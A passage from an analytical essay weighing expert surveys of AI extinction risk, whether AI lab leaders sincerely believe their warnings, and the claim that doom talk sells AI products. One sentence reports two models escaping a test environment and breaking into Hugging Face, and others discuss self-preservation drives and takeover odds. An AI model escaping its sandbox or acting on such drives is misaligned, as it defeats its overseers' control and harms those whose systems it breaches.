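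The same caution applies to a more recent survey of 475 members of that association, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Somebody who gave that answer might think that AGI will never arrive, or that a different approach will produce it soon.

### Does learning the arguments make people worry?

People who work on AI safety are far more worried than other AI researchers. Perhaps the others have never studied the arguments, or perhaps the arguments mostly attract people who are already worried. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out which beliefs explain the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety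 researchers, most of whom came through the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who thought that future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a misbehaving system. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". But the academics' average agreement with most of these statements was between 2.9 and 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many people must have been undecided or held a mixture of the two views.

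Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. This is a sensible position, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and hears others put it at 50% will think the risk is overstated but still want engineers to work on it.

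Field also asked how well people knew various technical terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People less familiar with such terms tended to be less worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

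The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The 15% who trusted the off switch were about four of 26 people, and some of the 26 were presumably safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work. If eight were safety researchers and none of them trusted the off switch, the share among the rest would be 22%. That would leave a much smaller gap, based on the answers of 18 people.

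Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what the term means. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms on Field's list, so a skeptic could equally argue that their fear comes from not knowing how the systems work. A correlation alone doesn't show that unfamiliarity explains either group's views.

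Field ran a small experiment, which is a better way to test whether people are calm only because they haven't heard the arguments. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about advanced technology, including an essay by Stuart Russell on alignment and a dramatic near-term scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If people were calm only because they hadn't heard the arguments, the warnings should have worried them more than the magazine article did. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but Field found no significant effect.

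This is weak evidence against the ignorance theory, because only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, and nobody can absorb a research field in five minutes. But the written comments suggest that some readers understood the argument well enough and rejected it. One, who probably wouldn't have been persuaded by more reading, complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and that by the same reasoning transistors would eventually become smaller than the smallest possible length.

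### Selection into safety work

In February 2026, the organizers of a small summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine of them, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among ESPAI's respondents.

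Surveys of AI safety researchers could find higher risk estimates because worried people are more likely to enter the field, even if nobody changes their mind after joining. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 machine-learning graduates, 200 put the risk at 25% and 800 put it at 2%. If one in ten of the worried graduates and one in a hundred of the others go into safety work, the field gains 20 worried people and 8 calm ones. A poll of those 28 would find a median of 25%, compared with 2% for all 1,000 graduates.

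The summit's organizers warned readers about this themselves. Critics went further, saying that the guests came mostly from one intellectual circle and that the organizers had circulated influential memos beforehand. Organizers can hardly avoid such problems at an event about existential risk, since people who think the risk is negligible have little reason to attend. The 25% figure is therefore useful for learning what the people who run AI safety organizations believe, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence about the size of the risk.

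People who went into AI safety because they were already worried aren't necessarily wrong, and they may know more about the risks than anyone else. Selection may also make machine learning researchers less worried as a group. Somebody who becomes convinced that more capable AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to spend a career making it more capable, so people with that view may be missing from a list of conference authors. To learn whether researchers' views led them to their field or came from working in it, a survey would have to question students before they choose a specialty and again several years later, which none of these surveys did.

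The summit's 25%, like ESPAI's 5%, covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Several people at the summit gave extinction alone a much lower probability. One put it below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Others disagreed about whether a future run by AI systems that preserve human values should count as disempowerment.

When the organizers asked where the field should direct its resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they leaned slightly toward spending less on the danger that AI itself takes over. So even the most worried experts would not always put additional money toward the danger that gets the attention outside the field. Some were presumably choosing whatever they thought most neglected.

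### Companies and universities

In August and September 2025, interviewers questioned 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Berkeley and Princeton. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. They expected AI systems to develop from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would follow. University researchers were more skeptical that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve the systems best at coding and research for internal use.

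The split may exist because company researchers see unreleased systems and know what is coming. It may also exist because people who expect explosive growth want to work where it would happen, or because owning shares in the companies makes such growth easier to believe in. All three explanations predict the same answers, so the 25 interviews can't show which is right.

In the larger surveys, industry respondents as a whole answered differently. Field's industry respondents agreed slightly more than the academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, with averages of 3.57 and 3.27, while safety researchers averaged 1.57. In the London survey, company employees were more likely than other respondents to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), and they were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. But most people who work on AI in industry don't work for a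 frontier company. Someone building a fraud detector for a bank has no more to gain from fear of superintelligence than a university lecturer does. An industry average mostly describes people outside the leading companies, so finding out whether those companies' employees exaggerate requires surveying them separately.

### Experts in other subjects

Recent surveys have also covered experts in government, war or diplomacy. This partly addresses Marcus's complaint that AI researchers know little about how societies hold up under attack. However, most of these surveys do not measure the chance of extinction.

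In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal describe a survey of foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. More than 80% expected fragmented governance of AI, and only 5% thought that domestic regulators and courts would keep up. Nearly 70% expected frontier companies to be the most powerful nonstate actors. More than 70% called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change, though they could still think an accident unlikely. The takeaways contain no estimate of existential risk, so they neither support nor contradict the figures from AI researchers.

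The Institute for Security and Technology questioned more than 100 national security practitioners to learn how they weigh the risk of losing control of AI against the benefits of having it. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, supported the project. The foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is by Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology. They compare the project to a calculation from 1942, when the physicist Arthur Compton had to decide what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be too high to go ahead with the first atomic bomb.

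According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. Each person chose both numbers, so the 61% would include someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 and would accept one in 100,000, but not someone who puts it at 10% and would accept 15%. The result is good evidence that many security professionals are uncomfortable with the present course, but it doesn't show whether they think catastrophe is more likely than machine-learning researchers do.

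MIT Sloan reports that 272 international experts in one study judged catastrophic risks from AI to be far above standard thresholds of tolerability. Those thresholds are usually very low for events that could kill many people, so a small probability is enough to exceed them. The catastrophes in the study included AI escaping control, but also people using AI to design biological weapons or deploy autonomous weapons.

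The newer survey measured a policy preference, and more than half of the AI researchers in it favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Sandle presents the result as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That may well be true, but researchers can want a slowdown because of job losses, cyberattacks or the power of a few companies, without thinking much about extinction. Others who see a real chance of extinction may oppose a slowdown because they fear a less careful rival would develop the technology first.

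### Putting the surveys side by side

The table compares these surveys with ESPAI. Only ESPAI and the summit poll used nearly the same wording to ask for the probability of an existential catastrophe.

| People questioned | Date | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 fellows of an AI association (Etzioni) | 2016 | When will superintelligence arrive? | 67.5% in more than 25 years; 25% never |
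| 655 published AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5% |
| 3,718 authors of AI papers (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June–July 2024 | What one thing worries you most about AI? | 3.4% existential risk; 4.0% alignment and control |
| 111 AI experts (Field) | Published 2025 | Are catastrophic risks overstated? Should researchers be concerned about them? | 43% agree; 77% agree |
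| 25 leading AI researchers (interviews) | August–September 2025 | Views on automating AI research | 20 call it one of the most severe and urgent risks |
| 59 AI safety leaders (summit poll) | February 2026 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| 350 foreign policy experts (Brandt and Segal) | 2026 | What will AI governance look like in 2035? | Over 80% expect fragmentation |
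| More than 100 security practitioners (Institute for Security and Technology) | Published September 2026 | Is the risk of catastrophe at or above your own threshold? | 61% yes |
| AI researchers (Sandle) | Reported November 2026 | Should frontier development slow or stop? | More than half in favor |

Different questions probably explain nearly all of the gap between ESPAI's 58% and the London survey's 3%. Both surveys sampled some of the same kinds of researcher, and ESPAI respondents who had published in different venues gave similar answers, so including more kinds of researcher is unlikely to change a result seventeenfold. Wording can also matter when everyone is asked for a probability, but its effect is smaller, since mentioning the loss of control only doubled ESPAI's median.

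Wording can't explain much of the gap between ESPAI's 5% and the summit's 25%. The two questions were almost the same, and the summit's covered a slightly shorter period, which should if anything have lowered the answers. ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, only a fifth of the way from 5% to 25%. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to who goes into safety work and who gets invited to such a summit.

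Some of the difference could be due to timing, since more than two years passed between the surveys. ESPAI's results were steady up to 2023, but opinions may have become less stable since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters who raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. This doesn't show that they became more afraid, because a larger impact isn't necessarily a worse one. The national security practitioners answered before the recent incidents in which companies lost control of frontier models, and Tkeshelashvili is sure they would have changed the results. O'Donovan and colleagues asked their question in summer 2024, so their 3% may also be out of date.

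## Whether the people who warn believe what they say

In anonymous surveys, many AI researchers say they see some risk of human extinction, even though they gain nothing by saying so. But surveys can't show whether Dario Amodei or Sam Altman means what he says publicly. Their earlier statements, private messages and sacrifices are better evidence. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 claimed that AI executives were hiding how frightened they were, the opposite of the usual accusation that they exaggerate the risks.

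### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a seven-post thread, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The first post had 169 million views by September 13, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). That was about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, which carried a similar warning.

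Coxon's complaint was narrower than many of the headlines. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

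In one of the posts, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He said this was not a marketing stunt and that, if anything, executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later, judging by the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

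Other employees agreed. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton of Anthropic called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, said the view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but he found the pace "frankly terrifying".

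These replies are good evidence that some people inside the companies are afraid, but they don't confirm everything in the thread. Someone who thinks AI "could" kill everyone may put the chance at 1% or at 50%. Hubinger's decade ends in 2036, and Coxon's ends around 2030. The account of private conversations with executives came from Coxon, who didn't name any of them. His colleagues confirmed that they were worried, but that doesn't show that their bosses say less in public than in private. Colleagues who thought he was wrong also had less reason to post.

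Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). According to paddo, Anthropic then told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", and two of OpenAI's safety staff, speaking for themselves, said the companies should slow down.

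Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, then largely sided with Coxon, who had quit, telling CNN on September 13 that he agreed with him "much more than I disagree with him". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), Amodei says that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

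### What they said before they had anything to sell

Shane Legg warned about AI before having a product to promote, which is evidence against the claim that company leaders invented the danger as advertising. Legg finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008, two years before co-founding DeepMind. Near the end, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, when DeepMind existed but had no product to advertise, Legg called AI the number one risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked for the probability of human extinction, Legg said that it might be 5% or 50% and that nobody had a good estimate.

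In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then running Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups, and OpenAI launched publicly ten months later.

Amodei's early record is less clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he worked on AI's risks as early as 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded", and links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he co-wrote. That paper is about accidents, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. It shows an early interest in alignment but not a fear of human extinction.

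Even some skeptics accept that the worry is old. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, grants that this worry helped motivate many founders of AI companies, but complains that people are hearing it is especially urgent just as those companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Early statements by Legg and Altman show that they didn't make up the danger to sell a product, but can't refute that complaint, because a person can hold a belief in 2015 and later keep repeating it mainly because it is useful.

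### Private messages from the OpenAI lawsuit

In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he had helped found as a nonprofit, over its turn toward profit. The case made years of private messages public. In an email of May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Coxon attributed nearly the same reasoning to Anthropic eleven years later.

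Altman's email to Musk is consistent with the blog post Altman had published three months earlier, so he was telling Musk the same thing he told the public. But the email is weak evidence that he was sincere. Musk was rich and had publicly compared AI to summoning a demon, and Altman wanted his help with a new laboratory. An ambitious person who felt no fear might have written the same email. In his complaint, Musk accuses Altman of preying on his concern about the existential dangers of AI.

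Messages that put the writer's own funding at risk are better evidence of what the writer believes. In September 2017, OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk, then their most important donor, objecting to the control he wanted over a planned for-profit company. They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and told Musk it would be a bad idea to create a structure that would let him become a dictator himself. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Sutskever and Brockman are unlikely to have taken that risk if they privately thought the technology was a gimmick.

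Still, Sutskever and Brockman were writing about one person using AGI to rule everyone else, which is a different fear from a machine killing everyone. The case also exposed a private diary from the same year, in which Brockman asked what would get him to a fortune of $1 billion. A person can want a billion dollars and also fear what the technology will do, so the diary doesn't prove that the email was insincere. But it does make it hard to believe that fear alone decided how OpenAI developed.

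### What they gave up

Because talk alone is weak evidence of belief, economists look for costly signals, which are acts that would be too expensive for someone who did not hold the belief they express. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is the clearest example in this field. He left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticizing it. He expected the refusal to cost him shares he had already earned, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take the shares of people who had refused to sign, so he kept his. But he expected to lose them when he refused, which is strong evidence that he was sincere.

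Coxon gave up less than the phrase "gave up his equity" suggests. He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest, so the shares he gave up were not yet his. Other accounts suggest an even shorter stay. paddo cites a report that he joined in July, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote of "six weeks on the job" in a reply that appears in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). His short stay is a fair reason to doubt how much he knew about Anthropic, but it has little bearing on whether he believed what he wrote.

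Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from inflating Anthropic's value. That was true, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, so he would benefit if frightening people about AI raised the value of AI companies. However, he also suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably hurt OpenAI's value. If he had wanted only money and attention, he could have waited two months to receive his first Anthropic shares and then posted the same thread. On balance, his resignation suggests that he was sincere, though it is weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's.

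Resigning also has rewards. Coxon was on CNN with Anderson Cooper the next evening. Kokotajlo went on to lead a nonprofit and co-write *AI 2027*, one of the most widely read scenarios about superintelligence. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and within two weeks had a job at Anthropic, which sells a competing product. Leaving a company is not much of a sacrifice if a rival offers similar work. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, which would be a bigger sacrifice if he sticks to it.

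Skeptics also noticed how well organized Coxon's announcement was. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and according to paddo, three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) describes what looked like a coordinated effort to publicize the resignation. The effort may well have been coordinated, but that is weak evidence of insincerity, because anyone who believed that everybody might die by 2030 would want as many people as possible to hear about it.

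### Why most of them keep working

Most people who voice these fears stay in their jobs. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, writes that the leading figures in AI beg the world to make them slow down and then go back to work, "pressing down on the accelerator with every fiber of their being". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and that the company was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter introducing that article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf complains that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share offering.

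An ordinary employee's decision to stay at an AI company proves little about whether they believe the warnings. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of extinction at 10% and thinks that quitting would lower it to 9.999%. Quitting would cost the engineer a large salary and perhaps valuable shares, and would make almost nobody safer. An engineer who works on safety might even think that quitting would raise the risk. The blog post *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI’s potential* (2026) raises the question of whether Coxon could have done more good by staying and pressing his concerns from within. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. He may be sincere, but nobody can offer him that trade, so he gives up no money by saying he would take it.

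A chief executive has fewer excuses, because what Anthropic does affects its rivals and what Amodei says affects governments. He could reply that a company without money falls behind, and that a less careful company would then lead. But this argument would justify almost any commercial decision. Karpf's objection shows that Amodei's fear has not yet made him give up anything as valuable as a share offering, though it doesn't show that he is lying.

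A joint statement by company employees in July 2026 has the same weakness. More than 1,200 people from the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. They described "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow it deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause.

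The signatories came from fiercely competing companies, so no single company's sales pitch can explain the whole list. The statement also followed a real scare. Shortly before it came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But an Anthropic employee risked nothing by signing a text that the chief executive had signed too. The statement is therefore better evidence that the worry is widespread inside the companies than that any particular signatory would make a sacrifice because of it.

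### People without an AI product

Financial motives are a poor explanation for Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and he said that part of him regretted his life's work. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, also spent decades developing the methods he now warns about. Both men became famous for helping to create this technology, and warning that it may end in disaster does not obviously help their reputations.

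Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI systems from human feedback, left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit research group. In his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that humanity will have irreversibly ruined its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He added that his numbers change from day to day, and that he might express the same belief as 33% on one day and 66% on another. Someone trying to frighten people would be unlikely to add that.

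All three have other interests. A warning can bring attention, donations and invitations to advise governments, and a researcher whose institute studies catastrophic risk needs people to think that the risk is worth studying. But seismologists also get these rewards, and few people conclude from this that they don't believe their own warnings about earthquakes.

### A sincere mistake

A better argument for skeptics is that the people who warn are sincere but have talked each other into their beliefs. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, takes this view of Coxon. Hamiel calls the prediction of extinction "absolutely preposterous" but thinks Coxon believes it because he worked in a place where such beliefs are common.

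Anthropic's employees could come to share a belief in the danger without anyone being dishonest. The company's founders left OpenAI to start a more safety-minded company, and it attracts people who already worry about AI. Coxon moved there because of its reputation for safety. New employees then spend their days among colleagues who share the worry, and anyone who finds it silly has a reason to work somewhere else. After a few years, hundreds of intelligent people may agree without having reached their conclusions independently. The replies to Coxon's thread should therefore not count as independent confirmations that the danger is real.

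Coxon described something similar to Mills. He said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. If a company can talk itself into exaggerated fears of its rivals, it could do the same about AI. But groups can also talk themselves into being too calm, and a company full of people who have never taken the danger seriously would be just as bad a place to judge it.

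### Whether experts understate the danger

Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears in public has a parallel in climate science. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared past projections with later observations. They found that scientists underestimated at least some important effects of global warming, and overestimated them less often. They suggested that scientists' professional norms, such as restraint and skepticism, make a dramatic result feel less scientific than a modest one, even when the evidence for both is equally good. Accusations of alarmism could also push scientists toward understatement.

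Some of Hinton's public estimates seem to understate his own worry. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was "more than 50%". The two figures may not cover quite the same outcome or period. Hinton has explained that his lower numbers take into account the opinions of less worried colleagues. This isn't dishonest, since it is sensible to give some weight to other experts, but people who hear only the lower figure don't learn how frightened he is. The day after Coxon resigned, he was still calling 10% a reasonable estimate on the BBC.

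Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 is a more awkward case. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 remark about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told them what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He still did not mention extinction, although two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement about it.

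More recently, executives seem to have toned down at least some of their warnings. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had softened his prediction about the loss of white-collar jobs, and that Altman had similarly changed his message, as their companies prepared to sell shares. These warnings were about work, so they aren't direct evidence about fears of extinction. But they suggest that a coming share offering can make executives sound calmer as well as more alarmed. A few weeks later, the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks.

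The comparison with climate science is limited. Brysse and colleagues could check projections against measurements of the climate, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction. They also studied scientists with a professional dislike of drama. The head of an AI company has reasons both to understate the danger, to reassure customers and regulators, and to overstate it, to convince investors that the technology is enormously powerful. Amodei doesn't seem to have hidden much, since his published estimate of 10% to 25% is at least as high as the figure his alignment lead gave in September. In a January 2026 essay, he criticized some of the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but also wrote that real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

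Hinton and Kokotajlo are therefore very unlikely to be pretending, and the employees who backed Coxon probably meant what they wrote. Amodei's warnings also seem sincere, although he has not yet lost much by making them. Altman is the hardest to judge. He plainly took the danger seriously in 2015, or at least said he did before he had a company to promote, but his public statements about it have varied so much with his audience that they are a poor guide to how afraid he is now.

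## The claim that danger sells AI products and shares

People who sincerely fear AI may still emphasize its dangers out of self-interest. The commercial version of this argument is that a warning that AI could kill everyone makes AI seem enormously powerful. That apparent power attracts investors, customers, recruits and journalists, who make the company more valuable. If each step is true, AI companies gain by frightening people, even if nobody planned it.

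### Who makes the argument

Critics called the 2023 pause letter "criti-hype", a word from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech. Richard Seymour quotes Vinsel's definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The critic need not work for the company. For example, a professor who warns that chatbots will soon control whole electorates has accepted the seller's claims about what chatbots can do.

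Soon after the 2023 extinction statement, the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark that "Doomsaying is great marketing." He argued that fear of AI could lead people to buy it, because they may worry that it will threaten humanity one day, but they have a more immediate fear of falling behind if they don't use it in their own business, agency or classroom. Calo knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were genuinely concerned. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the pause letter, and the sociologist Alex Hanna later argued in their book *The AI Con* that people who predict doom and people who promise abundance are two sides of the same coin.

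Several writers applied the argument to Jacob Coxon's resignation in autumn 2026, but they disagree about how deliberate the selling is. The accusation of intent is plainest in two headlines. The title of Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) continues "So It Can Fill Its Pockets", and the essay argues that stories of rogue AI impress potential investors. The subtitle of Tenbarge's *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026) refers to a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic." Seymour, by contrast, doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball accuses the industry of cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions most people can't understand, but adds that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves." Serazio says only that a warning can be both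 alarmist and an advertisement. These milder versions don't require anyone to lie, so testing the argument means looking for the effects it predicts.

Criti-hype also requires that AI's power be exaggerated, and Seymour argues in Jacobin that it is. Seymour describes a language model as a fixed function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In Seymour's view, researchers attribute goals to the model because this helps predict its output, and the extinction story then treats those goals as real causes that can produce new ones, such as self-preservation. But a chess program has no inner life either, and it will still give up a pawn to protect its king. It can win whether or not its opponent calls that a goal. A system's danger depends on what it reliably causes, and experiments can measure that without settling whether it wants anything.

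### Would anyone pay more for a dangerous company?

Most industries hide the dangers of their products. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes cause cancer, and airlines don't advertise how many people a crash could kill. If danger increased sales, companies would probably advertise it.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because smokers take on the risk by buying cigarettes. Somebody who buys shares in an AI company or subscribes to a chatbot is almost exactly as likely to die in an AI catastrophe as somebody who doesn't, so fear of extinction gives a selfish buyer hardly any reason not to buy. A danger to the customer, such as a chatbot that deletes the customer's files, gives a much stronger reason. By this reasoning, companies would be fairly willing to discuss extinction but reluctant to discuss everyday failures. Calo similarly suspected in Undark that calling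 attention to a hypothetical threat required far less sacrifice from AI companies than dealing with biased systems, surveillance and lost jobs.

A warning of extinction could even raise a company's share price, if it also persuaded investors that the company would do better than expected if everyone lived. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $100. A warning then persuades the investor that there is a 10% chance that everyone dies, which would make the share worthless, but that the share will be worth $112 if everyone lives. Its expected value is now 90% of $112, or $100.80. If the share would instead be worth $200, its expected value is $180.

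Warnings can also lead governments to restrict the technology. Suppose the warning in the $112 case also creates a one-in-five chance, if everyone lives, of a law that halves the share's value. The expected value then falls to about $91. The argument is coherent, but fear can raise or lower a company's value, depending on how much people believe each part of the message.

A company could also claim that its AI is powerful without mentioning danger. Dario Amodei did roughly that in October 2024, in a 14,000-word essay on how good the future could be if AI goes well. Critics can answer that people distrust boasts but tend to believe admissions, so admitting that a product is dangerous may be a more convincing way to say that it is powerful. This is plausible, and an experimenter could easily test it by showing two groups of investors the same description of a company, with a warning of extinction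 in only one version, and asking what they would pay for shares.

### Recruits, customers and advertisements

The best evidence for the claim concerns recruiting. Anthropic's reputation for safety drew Coxon, among others. When the company started in 2021, leading figures in the AI safety community encouraged engineers to apply, and wealthy allies invested. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a post critical of the company, Samin accuses Anthropic of publicly saying things that attract such people without clearly caring about them as an institution. He says dozens of its employees who work on making AI more capable would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

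Samin's number is only an estimate, but the mechanism is believable, since an engineer who fears AI has reason to prefer the company that seems most careful. It differs from the mechanism in Serazio's article because these recruits already believed that AI would be powerful, and the company attracts them by promising to be careful with it. Hiring frightened people is also risky for the company, because they may resign in public, as Coxon did.

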